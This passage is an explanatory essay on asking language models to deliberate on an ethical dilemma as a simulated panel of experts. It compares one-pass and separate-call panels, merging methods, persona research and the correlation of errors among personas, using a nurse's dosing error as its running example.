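# Asking a language model to deliberate on ethics as a panel of experts, compared with a single human decision-maker

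## How a language model is asked to answer as a panel

Panel-of-experts prompting means asking a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to answer a question as several named experts or stakeholders and, usually, to combine their views into one recommendation. People use it for school policy and business plans as well as for ethics. It appeals in ethics because hospitals already send hard cases to committees, and in about a minute a chatbot can produce something that reads like the record of a committee meeting. Some people think the panel brings in considerations that a single answer would miss. Others see one model speaking in several voices, and still others hold that an ethical decision needs a person who is accountable for it, however good the text is.

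For example, a hospital ward manager might learn that a colleague gave a patient the wrong dose of a drug, without causing harm, and have to decide whether to report the error. A report could help the hospital find out why the error happened, and the patient arguably has a right to an honest record. But it could also seriously hurt the colleague and make other staff slower to admit their mistakes. The manager could ask a model about this in at least three ways, illustrated by the prompts below.

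Illustration 1, a plain question:

> A colleague on my ward gave a patient the wrong dose of a drug. The patient came to no harm. Should I report the error? Give your reasons.

Illustration 2, a one-pass panel, in which a single response contains all the voices:

> A colleague on my ward gave a patient the wrong dose of a drug. The patient came to no harm. I have to decide whether to report the error. Write a discussion between a consequentialist, a deontologist, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and an experienced ward nurse. Each should give a view and reply to the others. End with one recommendation from the whole panel.

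Illustration 3, a separate-call panel with a vote. The manager sends this request five times, each time in a new conversation and with a different role in the first sentence, and then counts the last lines:

> You are a care ethicist. A ward manager has learned that a colleague gave a patient the wrong dose of a drug. The patient came to no harm. Should the manager report the error? Give your reasons in one paragraph. On the last line write only "report" or "do not report".

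Prompts of the second kind circulate widely. *AI-Simulated Panel Discussion Prompt* (Devra.D.663, 2025), a post in the user community of the learning-software company D2L, gives a formula: list the stakeholders, then "have them meet, discuss the question, and decide on an answer together". In one of the post's examples, a healthcare provider, a patient, a technologist and an ethicist discuss AI in diagnostics.

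Four of the five roles in the illustrations come from moral philosophy. A consequentialist judges an act by its outcomes and would ask which choice leads to the fewest future injuries and the least avoidable misery, including the colleague's. A deontologist holds that some duties and rights apply whatever the outcome, so if the manager has a duty to report errors, it still applies even though the patient was lucky. A virtue ethicist starts from character and asks what an honest, fair and courageous manager would do. A care ethicist gives weight to particular relationships and to people's dependence on one another, such as the patient's trust in the ward and the manager's responsibility for a colleague who may be frightened.

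People who hold the same theory can still reach different verdicts. A consequentialist who expects a punitive inquiry to lead staff to hide other errors could argue against a report, while one who expects the hospital to correct a badly labelled vial would argue for it. The role description doesn't specify which outcome the consequentialist expects, so the model supplies that in its text. The fifth role, the ward nurse, is defined by a job rather than a theory. Designers often mix the two kinds of role. In ADEPT, a debate system that the Uehiro Oxford Institute presents on its blog, one panel on scarce intensive-care resources included a consequentialist, a deontologist, a virtue ethicist, an intensive-care nurse and a disability-rights advocate.

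### What a persona changes

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a language model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), which assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. The surrounding software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence, and repeats. The text already in the sequence, including the user's prompt, therefore affects what follows.

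A persona is a role that the user describes in the prompt. It affects the answer because a language model's output depends on the text that comes before it. After the words "You are a care ethicist", the most likely continuation is the sort of thing a care ethicist would write, based on the articles, interviews and forum threads in the training data. The user is still prompting the same network, not one separately trained in care ethics.

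Shanahan and colleagues compare such a system to an improviser rather than an actor who has learned a part, and they illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object and sticks to it, whereas a model produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user regenerates the final reveal, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. By the same reasoning, a simulated deontologist has no settled opinion about the dosing error before the model generates the text of that opinion, and a second run may produce a different one.

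Their analysis concerns models that have had only their first training, on large bodies of text. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend it to the assistants people use, which have been trained further. They argue that the first phase teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that the later phase refines one of these, the helpful Assistant that users normally meet. As part of the evidence, they cite research in which models represent the Assistant with the same internal representations they use for human and fictional characters. They are unsure how complete the account is.

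If this is roughly right, a request for a deontologist goes to a model whose training has already favoured one character's manners and judgements. With no persona in the prompt, the user gets that character's answer to the dosing question. The answer a model tends to give without a persona is its default stance. One has to measure how much of that stance remains when the model answers as a deontologist, but there is some reason to doubt that a one-line role displaces it for long. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that simple role prompts are superficially effective but unreliable, as characters tend to slip out of role in long exchanges, when the scenario changes, and in simulations of decision-making. A panel that argues for several rounds and then has to decide involves both a long exchange and simulated decision-making.

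### One response or several

In a one-pass panel the order of the speakers matters. Write x for the prompt and V₁, V₂ and V₃ for the first three speeches. The probability of the three together is

P(V₁, V₂, V₃ | x) = P(V₁ | x) × P(V₂ | x, V₁) × P(V₃ | x, V₁, V₂).

If the consequentialist speaks first and recommends making a report, the model writes the deontologist's speech as a continuation of a text that already contains that recommendation. The deontologist may agree, or may object because written panel discussions usually contain an objection by about that point. Either way, the speech depends partly on its place in the script. The other panelists also influence the first speech, since the prompt has already listed the whole cast and asked for a joint recommendation at the end. Many current models also generate reasoning before the visible answer, and that reasoning can contain a plan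 for the entire discussion, including its ending.

Separate calls remove this dependence. With c for the description of the case and e₁, e₂ and e₃ for the roles, the probability of the three speeches becomes

P(V₁ | c, e₁) × P(V₂ | c, e₂) × P(V₃ | c, e₃),

and no speech appears among the conditions for another. The care ethicist cannot echo the nurse. This holds only if each request goes into a fresh conversation; in a single long chat the earlier answers stay in the sequence and the manager is back to something close to a one-pass panel. It also holds only until the answers meet. If the manager pastes all five into a second round and asks each persona to reply, every later speech continues a text that contains the others. And even before that, the manager does not have five independent judges, because one network with one default stance has produced all five answers.

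Both designs need a way to combine several answers into one, which is called aggregation. The vote in the third illustration is the most transparent method, and with five voters and two options it cannot tie. But it can only return an option that the manager thought to write down. The best course may be to speak to the colleague first and then file the report together, which a vote between "report" and "do not report" cannot produce. A synthesis can produce it, but the model writes the synthesis too, and it can drop a minority view without anyone noticing unless the user goes back to the individual answers. A third method is to pick the best single answer and discard the rest. This requires a judge, which in automated systems is often the model again.

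### Where the method came from

The immediate predecessor of these prompts used one expert at a time. In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had a model describe the ideal person to answer each question, after showing it three examples of questions paired with such descriptions. For a question about the structure of an atom, it described a physicist with a deep understanding of subatomic particles. The researchers then put the description in front of the question and asked for an answer. They did this with GPT-3.5 for 52,000 instructions of all kinds, then had GPT-4 compare the expert answers with plain ones for a random sample of 500. GPT-4 preferred the expert answer in 48.5% of cases and the plain answer in 23%.

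The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words against 108. Xu and colleagues suggest the extra length may reflect thoroughness, but a judge that simply favors long answers would have shown the same preference, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models* (2024) tested whether an expert persona makes a model more accurate on reasoning benchmarks. The average gain was 1%, which was not statistically significant (p = .21).

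These results are compatible, because an expert persona may make an answer fuller and more appealing to readers without making it right more often. Both studies used single-answer prompts with one persona, on models that are several generations old, so neither bears directly on panels. They still suggest a concern for ethics, where there is no answer key and much of what a reader can see is how full the answer is.

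*Tree of thought prompting* (Hulbert, May 2023) contains a short prompt that asks the model to imagine three experts. Each expert writes down one step of thinking and shares it with the group before they all go on to the next. This is a one-pass panel, although Hulbert meant it for reasoning problems, not moral ones.

Later designers borrowed from procedures for running human groups, chiefly the Nominal Group Technique, which Delbecq and Van de Ven devised. *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* (McMillan, King and Tully, 2016) describes its four stages. Participants first spend up to twenty minutes silently thinking or writing down ideas on their own. A facilitator then goes round the table, taking one idea at a time from each person and recording it word for word, with no discussion. The group talks only in the third stage, to make sure that everyone understands each item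 and to merge those that overlap. Finally, each participant privately ranks a fixed number of favourites, commonly five, with five points for the most important, and the facilitator adds up the scores. The method is still in use. In *Addressing psychosocial vulnerability in rare diseases*, European experts spent ten minutes on the silent stage.

This structure is meant to stop a dominant participant from steering the group. Participants write down their ideas before hearing from the most senior person, and they rank the ideas confidentially. McMillan and colleagues add that organisers usually form groups of people with fairly equal status, because people with less power might not contradict those with more.

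Unlike this procedure, the second illustration has no silent stage, and its five voices begin with the discussion. The third illustration has the silent stage and the private vote but no discussion between them, so a user who wants all four stages has to combine the two illustrations. Do, Duong and colleagues (2024) did a version of this in *Multi-expert Prompting Improves Reliability, Safety and Usefulness of Large Language Models*, with separate calls for the experts' answers and a single response to merge them. A separate-call panel that feeds the answers back between rounds is closer to the Delphi technique, a RAND Corporation method from 1953. Experts in a Delphi panel never meet. They fill in questionnaires, see the group's median rating and a selection of comments, and rate again.

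The simulated panel follows the human technique less closely than it appears to. A simulated nurse has no career to protect from a simulated consultant, which removes one reason for private ballots, but the nurse may still defer because nurses in the training text so often do. The human technique also assumes that participants bring their own knowledge, whereas the personas' only information about this ward is what the manager typed.

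### What to compare a panel with

Whether a panel is worth having depends on what the ward manager would have had otherwise, and there are four candidates.

One comparison is with the same model's plain answer, which isolates what the panel format adds. The plain answer is harder to improve on than one might expect, because it can already contain several moral vocabularies. BMJ's *Meet your new medical ethicist* (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 a medical-ethics test without asking for a panel. The model scored 43 out of 44, where most people score between 39 and 42. Its reasoning drew on Beauchamp and Childress's four principles, which are respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice, and it added integrity, professionalism and prudence. This was a single test, run once, but it means that a panel that mentions duties, consequences and character does not necessarily add anything the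 plain answer would have left out. A fair comparison would also let the plain answer run as long as the panel's.

A panel can also be compared with one human. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice* (2023) made a similar comparison, but with single GPT-4 answers instead of a panel. It showed readers advice on the same ethical dilemmas from GPT-4 and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and asked which was more useful. Appiah sets a high standard, but he gives advice that somebody else acts on. The ward manager is a decision-maker in a fuller sense, who can ask the colleague what happened and look at the drug chart, and who will have to defend the choice afterwards.

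The third candidate, one human advised by a panel, is probably closest to how people would use the method. A study of it should measure the manager's decision and understanding of the reasons for it. The quality of the panel's text matters only as far as it changes those. The right control is the same manager reading a plain answer instead of the panel's.

The format imitates a human committee, whose members know different things. A pharmacist might remember the same mix-up from last spring, and a patient representative might ask whether anyone has told the patient. Members can also refuse to agree, and the manager can go back to them a month later and ask why. But a manager who hears of the error at the end of a night shift may have to choose before a committee can meet.

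## The view that a simulated panel widens ethical analysis

People who favour panel-of-experts prompting for ethics often object that a single answer can look complete and still leave out a whole group of people or a whole kind of reason. If the ward manager reads three good paragraphs about honesty and patient safety, the manager may not notice that the answer never considers what an inquiry would do to the colleague. Each role on a panel comes with typical concerns, so a prompt that names five roles will probably bring more concerns into the text than one that names none. A defender of this view can accept that the personas have no convictions and that one network writes them all, because the claim is only that the manager ends up with a better list of things to think about.

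Do and colleagues use a moral example to motivate Multi-expert Prompting, their method for merging the answers of several simulated experts. When they gave a model the single persona of an ethicist and asked whether eating meat is ethical, it answered no. They object that this answer is simplistic and dismisses the views of people who eat meat. With three experts, the answer also considered nutrition and the environment.

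The example compares three personas with one, though, and doesn't include an answer given without a persona. A model told to speak as an ethicist may be more likely to deliver a verdict, because ethicists in the training data often do so when asked about meat. Without a persona, the model might have mentioned nutrition anyway. So the example is good evidence against asking a lone expert but weaker evidence for asking a panel.

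### How three experts become one answer

Multi-expert Prompting begins as a separate-call panel. The model lists three experts who could answer the question, with one sentence about each. It is instructed to choose experts who differ from one another and have fairly general fields. The model then answers the question once as each expert, without seeing the other answers. Some independent evidence supports this separation. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024) found that groups of Llama 3 agents did better on knowledge and logic tasks when each agent first wrote its own solution, and that longer discussions made the results worse.

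To see how the merging works, take an invented example in which the ward manager's question produces a patient-safety officer, a clinical ethicist and a staff counsellor. The safety officer recommends a report today, because the hospital can't fix a misleading label it doesn't know about. The ethicist also recommends a report today, and adds that someone should tell the patient. The counsellor wants to wait a week so that the colleague can get support first, and suggests finding out how long the colleague's shift had been. All three oppose punishment.

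A single response then goes through seven subtasks:

1. List the points on which more than half of the experts agree. Here these are a report today and no punishment.
2. List the conflicts and say who holds which view. The counsellor's week of delay conflicts with the other two answers.
3. Resolve the conflicts, using the model's own knowledge and the agreed points. The result might be a report today, after a conversation with the colleague.
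4. List the points that only one expert made and that are not in conflict with the others. These are telling the patient and asking about the shift.
5. Collect the points from steps 1, 3 and 4.
6. Write one answer that contains them.
7. Choose the most accurate and useful of the four answers, meaning the merged one and the three originals.

Unlike the vote in the third illustration, the merged answer covers when to report, whom to speak to first and what to do about the patient.

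A point that only one expert makes survives as long as nobody disputes it. But suppose the safety officer and the counsellor had both argued against telling the patient, on the grounds that no harm was done. The ethicist's point would then have entered step 3 as the minority side of a conflict. The model would have judged it against a list of what the majority already believed, and it might never have reached the manager. The patient's claim to an honest account would be just as strong if two of the three roles argued against it, so a majority step can remove a sound minority view.

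A simulated panel doesn't always widen the analysis. Do and colleagues describe a question about a superstition. A superstition expert and a folklore historian both answered that it brings bad luck, while an animal behaviourist answered that it has no real effect. The merged answer kept the behaviourist's point, which was correct, while two rival methods of combining answers returned "bad luck". However, the three undergraduates who rated samples of the models' work found that both models had trouble picking out points unique to one expert and sometimes misread where the experts disagreed, and a minority view depends on both of these steps.

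### What the tests measured

Do and colleagues ran their tests on GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, which are now old and weak models. One benchmark was TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods. They scored the answers with a version of GPT-3.5 trained for the purpose. The table gives the share of truthful answers from GPT-3.5 under several set-ups. Comparing these separates the effect of having different experts from the effect of the merging procedure.

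| Set-up | Truthful answers |
|---|---|
| One plain answer | 68.05% |
| One expert persona (ExpertPrompting) | 80.66% |
| Several answers without different experts, merged by the seven subtasks | 78.38% |
| Several answers from the same expert, merged by the seven subtasks | 80.54% |
| Three different experts, merged by a one-line instruction | 82.37% |
| Three different experts, merged by the seven subtasks | 89.35% |

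I wouldn't rely much on any single row, but together the rows are about the best evidence here that a simulated panel widens ethical analysis.

Every set-up beat the single plain answer. Compared with the single expert persona, however, merging several answers brought no gain unless they came from different experts. Using three different experts added less than two points when their answers were merged with a one-line instruction, while using different experts together with the seven subtasks added almost nine. Adding more experts did not help, and with ten the figure fell to 84.82%.

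Do and colleagues also used 528 open-ended questions from 32 subjects, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. On average, it rated the three-expert answer more informative than another method's answer in 75% of comparisons and more useful in 76.5%. Length explains part of this advantage. Mistral's three-expert answers averaged 168 tokens, compared with 47 for its plain answers. When the researchers told the other methods to write 170 tokens as well, the single-expert answers were rated slightly better on informativeness, but the three-expert answers were still rated better on usefulness.

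In this test, an answer is truthful if it avoids popular falsehoods, and informative if it offers details, perspectives and supporting evidence. None of the scores measures moral quality, so advice about the dosing error could be rated both truthful and informative and still give the colleague's embarrassment more weight than the patient's right to know.

### Rerunning the committee

Another argument for simulated panels is that a user can change only the members, keeping the case, the options and the procedure fixed, and compare the conclusions. This argument doesn't depend on any single run being better than a plain answer. A hospital ethics committee considers a case with whatever members it happens to have, and the same people can't meet again as if they had never heard it. Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, calls such committees "singular configurations" and argues that they make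 it hard to see how a different mix of members would have changed the conclusion.

Zohny built the debate system ADEPT to do this. Each persona's text file sets out its main principle, the questions it typically asks, how it decides and which lines of argument it avoids. The software sends a separate request for each speech, includes the earlier speeches in it, and saves every prompt and vote. This makes ADEPT a separate-call panel with exchange between the personas. In two debates about scarce ventilators, replacing two of the six personas changed the arguments and alliances but not the winning policy. Zohny judges the system by how many different justifications it brings out, whether a reader can trace them, and how it responds to a change of members, rather than by whether it finds the right answer.

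The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics* describes such a system as a laboratory rather than an oracle. It adds that outsiders rarely see the arguments a real committee rejected, but can read all of those a simulated panel rejected. Zohny also suggests using the system to teach ethics and to let a health board test a draft policy on several simulated panels before adopting it.

The ward manager could run the original panel, then swap the virtue ethicist for a patient representative, then swap the nurse for a hospital lawyer. If the hospital's need to know about the error comes up in every version, that reason probably doesn't depend on who is on the panel. If only the patient representative raises the question of telling the patient, the manager has learned that the first panel missed it. The manager might also ask whether anyone on the real ward has the job of raising that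 question.

The argument that a simulated panel widens ethical analysis is good, and I think it is stronger than the claim that a panel gives better answers, but it depends on running the panel more times than most users will.

A language model's answers to the same prompt vary by chance, so a difference between two panels means little until the user has run each one several times. Zohny ran each panel once and says that two debates are too few to establish how the system typically behaves. The material a panel adds may also be false. In one debate, the care ethicist gave inaccurate citations for claims about moral distress and public confidence. A rerun also reveals only the gaps that somebody thinks to test. The blog post gives the example of an indigenous health advocate, without whom certain injustices might never come up.

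### Whether the personas do the work

If a panel's main benefit is coverage, a user might get the same benefit by asking for coverage directly. *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) tested a prompt of this kind, with one model, one answer and no experts. The prompt tells the model to write five first-person sections in which it introduces a protagonist, lists the stakeholders and what each has at stake, follows the consequences of each option at least two steps ahead, states what remains uncertain, and finally commits to a decision.

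Cooper and Velásquez tested four models (GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast) on 100 everyday dilemmas. They counted how often the reasoning named at most one party with a stake in the outcome, which they called stakeholder collapse, and how often it mentioned no unknowns and contained no hedges, which they called uncertainty suppression. When the prompt only told the models to think step by step, stakeholder collapse occurred in 15–31% of answers, depending on the model, and uncertainty suppression in 50–72%. With the five sections, stakeholder collapse fell to about 1% or less, and uncertainty suppression to between 1% and 24%.

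The five-section answers were also five to seven times as long, so the researchers added a control with a similar length limit. A single sentence told the models to think in detail, explore "every relevant perspective" and state their uncertainty before committing. This cut stakeholder collapse to 0–3% and uncertainty suppression to 0–14%, so most of the improvement on these two measures could be obtained by asking for it directly.

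On three of the four models, five-section answers still named more stakeholders than control answers in roughly 90–95% of pairs, counting ties as half. For uncertainty, the detailed figures show a substantial advantage on only two models, little difference on Claude Haiku 4.5 and a disadvantage on Grok, although the abstract reports an advantage on three.

Cooper and Velásquez then removed one section at a time, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 30 of the dilemmas. Without the stakeholder section, the model named fewer stakeholders, and without the uncertainty section, it expressed much less uncertainty. Removing the protagonist, the part most like a persona, made no measurable difference.

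The study supports the claim that a current model doesn't need personas in order to name more of the people affected. It doesn't show that personas add nothing, because it did not include a panel of experts for comparison. Its measures also closely follow the prompt, which requires the model to list stakeholders, and other models did the counting, with no human raters. More importantly for ethics, the measures count the parties named, not the kinds of moral reason considered. An answer could name the patient, the colleague, the ward staff and the hospital, but consider only the consequences for each of them. The five sections explicitly cover consequences but not duties or rights. A deontologist on a panel might raise those, but a sixth section could also cover them.

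Older evidence is more favorable to role-play. In *Skin-in-the-Game* (Sel, Shanmugasundaram and colleagues, 2024), a series of prompts had a single model identify the stakeholders, imagine the consequences for them, put itself in the place of each one, and estimate the best and worst cases. The model played stakeholders rather than experts. Each test question described two unrelated situations, and the model had to judge whether the main character in each had acted wrongly. With these prompts, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 42% to 71%, and GPT-4's from 78% to 86%. When the components were added one by one, the role-play and the risk assessment contributed the most.

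In these models, imagining the stakeholders' perspectives seems to have helped moral judgement more than merely listing the stakeholders. But most people would agree on the answers to the questions, so a model that gets more of them right has become better at recognising ordinary wrongdoing. The ward manager already knows that hiding errors is generally wrong. The difficulty is weighing that against what a report would do to the colleague and to other staff.

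### What a debate can add

Cooper and Velásquez also built a panel, but with stakeholders instead of experts. Three agents took the roles of the person who decides, the person most affected and a third party. Each wrote a five-section statement, replied to the others and restated its position. In the simplest version, which gave the agents a fixed list of actions, all three agreed in 6% of debates. When they could propose other actions, full agreement rose only to 9%, but 73% of the final-round statements proposed a new action.

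The 73% is probably the study's most interesting number for the view that a simulated panel widens ethical analysis, because a panel that can propose its own options may find one the manager would not have put on a ballot.

The researchers then added another model as a moderator. When it showed the agents a compromise, none rejected it, but each wanted a different change, so full agreement fell to zero. The moderator then combined the requested changes into one new proposal, which the agents could only accept or reject. All three accepted in 78 of the 82 debates that reached this stage, the 95% that the paper reports. In the other 18 of the 100 debates, there was no compromise to vote on. If those debates count as failures, the acceptance rate is 78%.

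Cooper and Velásquez take the acceptances as a sign that agents revise their positions when someone addresses their objections. That may be right, but stance homogenization, the tendency of simulated speakers to drift towards agreement, could also produce that many acceptances. The four rejections among the 246 individual votes are more informative. They came from roles whose interests the proposal damaged, such as the senior colleague in a whistleblowing case. A manager who reads only the final proposal would miss them.

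### Expert personas and cheaper alternatives

The evidence that expert personas improve a model's answers is mixed, and most of it comes from tests in which one persona gives one answer to a question outside ethics. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert personas usually helped or made no significant difference, but irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, sometimes lowered scores by almost 30 percentage points. Giving a simulated nurse a name and a hobby to make the discussion livelier therefore risks worse answers for no obvious benefit.

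*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports a clearer drawback. On a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. Personas did improve tone and format in several kinds of writing, and a "safety monitor" persona raised the models' refusal rate for harmful requests on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%. Hu and colleagues suggest that personas strengthen habits from the later stages of training, such as style and caution, but interfere with the recall of facts. If so, a simulated ethics panel could give advice that sounds more careful but is slightly less reliable on facts.

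Personas may be most useful for requests for advice. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 open-ended questions and had Claude Haiku 4.5 score the answers out of five. When software chose a suitable expert persona for each question, the average score for depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92, but clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. The overall averages were almost identical. On the 850 questions that asked for advice, answers averaged 4.40 with the expert persona and 4.38 without it. On questions that asked for an explanation, they averaged 4.32 with it and 4.44 without it. The ward manager is asking for advice, so a persona might help, but the difference is too small to be a strong reason for using a panel.

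A panel also uses more computation than a single answer, and generating nine responses gives it an advantage over generating one. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, controlled for this with 23 small open-weight models. In their debates, three agents answered separately and then revised their answers over two more rounds, for a total of nine responses. The control was a majority vote among nine independent answers from the same model. Across four tasks in mathematics and general knowledge, one agent averaged 80.4%, the debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. The debate used 3.4 times as many tokens as the vote, and nearly all of the debate's benefit came from the first exchange of answers.

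Debates with personas averaged 81.9%, which was worse than debates without them. Ferreira and colleagues expected variety among the personas to help, and it did to some extent. Three nearly identical personas lowered the results most, while three very different ones lowered them less.

This seems to contradict Do and colleagues, who found that answers from three different experts easily beat several answers that did not come from different experts. The personas may explain the difference. Do and colleagues had the model choose experts to fit each question, whereas Ferreira and colleagues used eccentric styles of reasoning, including a Zen master who speaks in koans. An animal behaviourist has relevant knowledge for a question about a superstition, but it's less clear how the Zen master would help with arithmetic. The tasks differ too. A majority vote works well when there is one right answer,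 but it can't combine the useful parts of three paragraphs of advice.

How the personas differ may also matter. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) tested the small model Qwen3-8B on creative tasks and found that agents with distinct ways of thinking kept more variety during a debate than agents with personas from different fields. A moral theory is arguably closer to a way of thinking than to a field. If the result carries over to ethics, a consequentialist and a deontologist would continue to differ more than a nurse and a pharmacist, but a test on creative tasks can't establish that.

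A fair test would compare the ward manager's five expert answers with five plain answers from fresh conversations, merged with the same care. Researchers could show both results to experienced ward staff, without saying which is which, and ask them to mark every consideration that bears on the decision. They should also ask which considerations the staff would have missed, because a longer list is of little use to a manager who had already thought of everything on it.

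## The view that the panel is one model speaking in several voices

Suppose all five personas in the ward manager's separate-call panel vote to report the dosing error. On a real committee, a unanimous vote of five would be good evidence, because the members tend to make different mistakes. Sceptics argue that the simulated vote is much weaker evidence. The same network, trained on the same data, produced all five answers, so whatever caused a mistake in the care ethicist's answer may also have caused one in the nurse's.

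A sceptic can admit that the experts sound different but still doubt that they reason independently. The deontologist will mention duty and the nurse will mention the drug trolley, but both may recommend making a report because the underlying model tends to recommend it.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, offer an explanation of why this might happen. They treat a model that has had only its first training as a mixture of speakers. If c is the conversation so far, u the next utterance and z a possible speaker, then

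P(u | c) = Σ P(u | c, z) × P(z | c), summed over all the speakers z.

A new context can move most of the probability to a very different speaker. Training the model as an assistant rewards one consistent voice, so on this account the speaker then depends much less on the context. Kang and colleagues compared seven open-weight models before and after such training, using ordinary dialogue rather than ethical cases. The assistant versions gave human text a much lower probability than their own text, while the earlier versions gave both almost equal probability. This fits the view of Marks and colleagues that assistant training favours a single Assistant character, but it doesn't show how far a prompt such as "You are a care ethicist" can move a model away from that character.

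### How much a unanimous vote is worth

The usual argument for voting goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more often than wrong, and the voters make their mistakes independently, a majority becomes more reliable as more people vote. Take five independent judges who are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. The majority is right when at least three of them are, and the probability of that is

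10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84.

If the five judges always agree, the majority is right 70% of the time, and the last four votes add nothing.

Most panels fall somewhere between these cases. Let r be the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the judges always make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, takes a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish and applies it to panels of language models:

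effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each of n judgements has error variance σ², their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The effective number is the number of independent judgements whose average would have the same variance. This number cannot exceed 1/r, however many personas the user adds.

The values of r in the table are illustrative, not measured. The last column also depends on how the judges' errors come to be correlated. It assumes that, with probability r, all five judges repeat one shared judgement, and that otherwise each judges separately.

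| Correlation r | Effective number of judges in a panel of six | Chance that a majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% |

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective number measures how much independent information a panel has lost, but doesn't predict how often its majority will be right. That also depends on the pattern of errors, such as whether all the judges get a few hard questions wrong or a small group of them is repeatedly wrong on the same questions.

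Voting can also reduce accuracy. If each of five independent judges is right only 40% of the time, their majority is right about 32% of the time. So if a model's default stance tends to be wrong on some type of case, such as errors that harmed nobody, adding personas could make the wrong answer look better supported.

### What counts as a mistake

This arithmetic assumes that an answer can be right or wrong, which is controversial in ethics. A moral realist thinks there is a fact about whether the manager ought to report the error, and a persona can get it wrong. Someone else might call a verdict right if well-informed people would accept it after hearing each other's reasons, or if the manager would still endorse it after learning everything relevant. Part of the question is a factual prediction about whether a report would lead the hospital to fix a label or lead the staff to hide their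 next mistake, and a panel can get that wrong as it could any other prediction.

Correlation still matters if no verdict is right. The manager might then want to know how much reasonable people disagree, and five answers from one default stance are poor evidence of that. The sceptic can talk about correlated answers instead of correlated errors.

Researchers who measure errors usually use agreement with other people as the standard. Kohli counts an answer as right if it matches the majority of 100 human annotators. That is reasonable for his questions, which are mostly about whether one sentence follows from another, but in ethics, researchers using this standard would count a sound minority view as a mistake.

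### How different the personas are

The closest measurement of correlation between personas comes from a literary task. For *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026) wrote 31 personas, of which 18 were practitioners, such as a postcolonial critic and an ethicist, and 13 were lay people, such as a taxi driver. In separate calls, without discussion, each persona decided which of two stories was more similar to a third. The practitioners' errors had an average correlation of 0.39 and the lay people's 0.46. By Kish's formula, five personas with a correlation of 0.39 would count as about two independent judges.

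The sceptic therefore can't say that five personas are always one judge. Voting also improved accuracy with Qwen3-14B, from about 69% for a single persona on average to about 74% for a vote of all 31, although the gains levelled off as the panel grew. The benefit of expertise is less clear, since the ethicist scored 65.8% across the study's three models and a pirate scored 66.0%.

The feminist literary critic persona scored lowest. Upravitelev and colleagues suggest that some of its readings may have been valid but missing from the answer key. An ethics panel would have the same problem if researchers scored it against a majority verdict, because a persona could lose points for raising something the majority had overlooked.

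Moral questions provide better evidence for the sceptic. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, created 1,144 personas with 26 characteristics each, including political ideology. They had eight models rate 131 ethical scenarios on a five-point scale as each persona, in single answers without discussion. Ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model's ratings. Qwen3-4B hardly varied its ratings, and on 17 scenarios its rating was the same for all 1,144 personas. CoSER-Llama-8B, a model trained for role-play, used almost the whole scale, but ideology explained no more of the variance in its ratings.

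These personas were ordinary people, and most of the models were small. Naming a moral theory in the prompt also guides the model's reasoning more directly than listing someone's politics among 25 other facts. Deontologist and consequentialist personas may therefore differ more than these did. But the study is a good reason to check whether a persona has changed the verdict or only the wording.

Stronger models don't necessarily follow personas better. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) compared people's visual judgements with those of models given personas based on the same people. The persona didn't bring any frontier model's choices closer to those of the person it described. Examples of people's real choices helped, and helped just as much without the persona as with it. If this carries over to ethics, the manager might learn more by pasting in what nurses said about earlier incidents than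 by asking the model to be an experienced nurse.

Still, the same model can make different mistakes when the prompt changes. Hossain and colleagues had five small models choose the better of two answers, using two prompts for each model. On one dataset, the errors from two prompts to the same model were slightly less correlated than the errors of different models, but on another they were clearly more correlated. Neither prompt used a persona, but the result means that knowing the answers come from one model isn't enough to determine r, which has to be measured for the task in question.

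### A narrower set of values

Personas that share a default stance may also give similar reasons. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) compared the reasons models and people gave on 1,618 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. For each dilemma, the researchers collected as many model answers as there were human judgements, about 32 on average, asking for each answer separately. Each answer gave a verdict and a short rationale. Software then identified the moral values in each rationale and sorted them into 60 categories.

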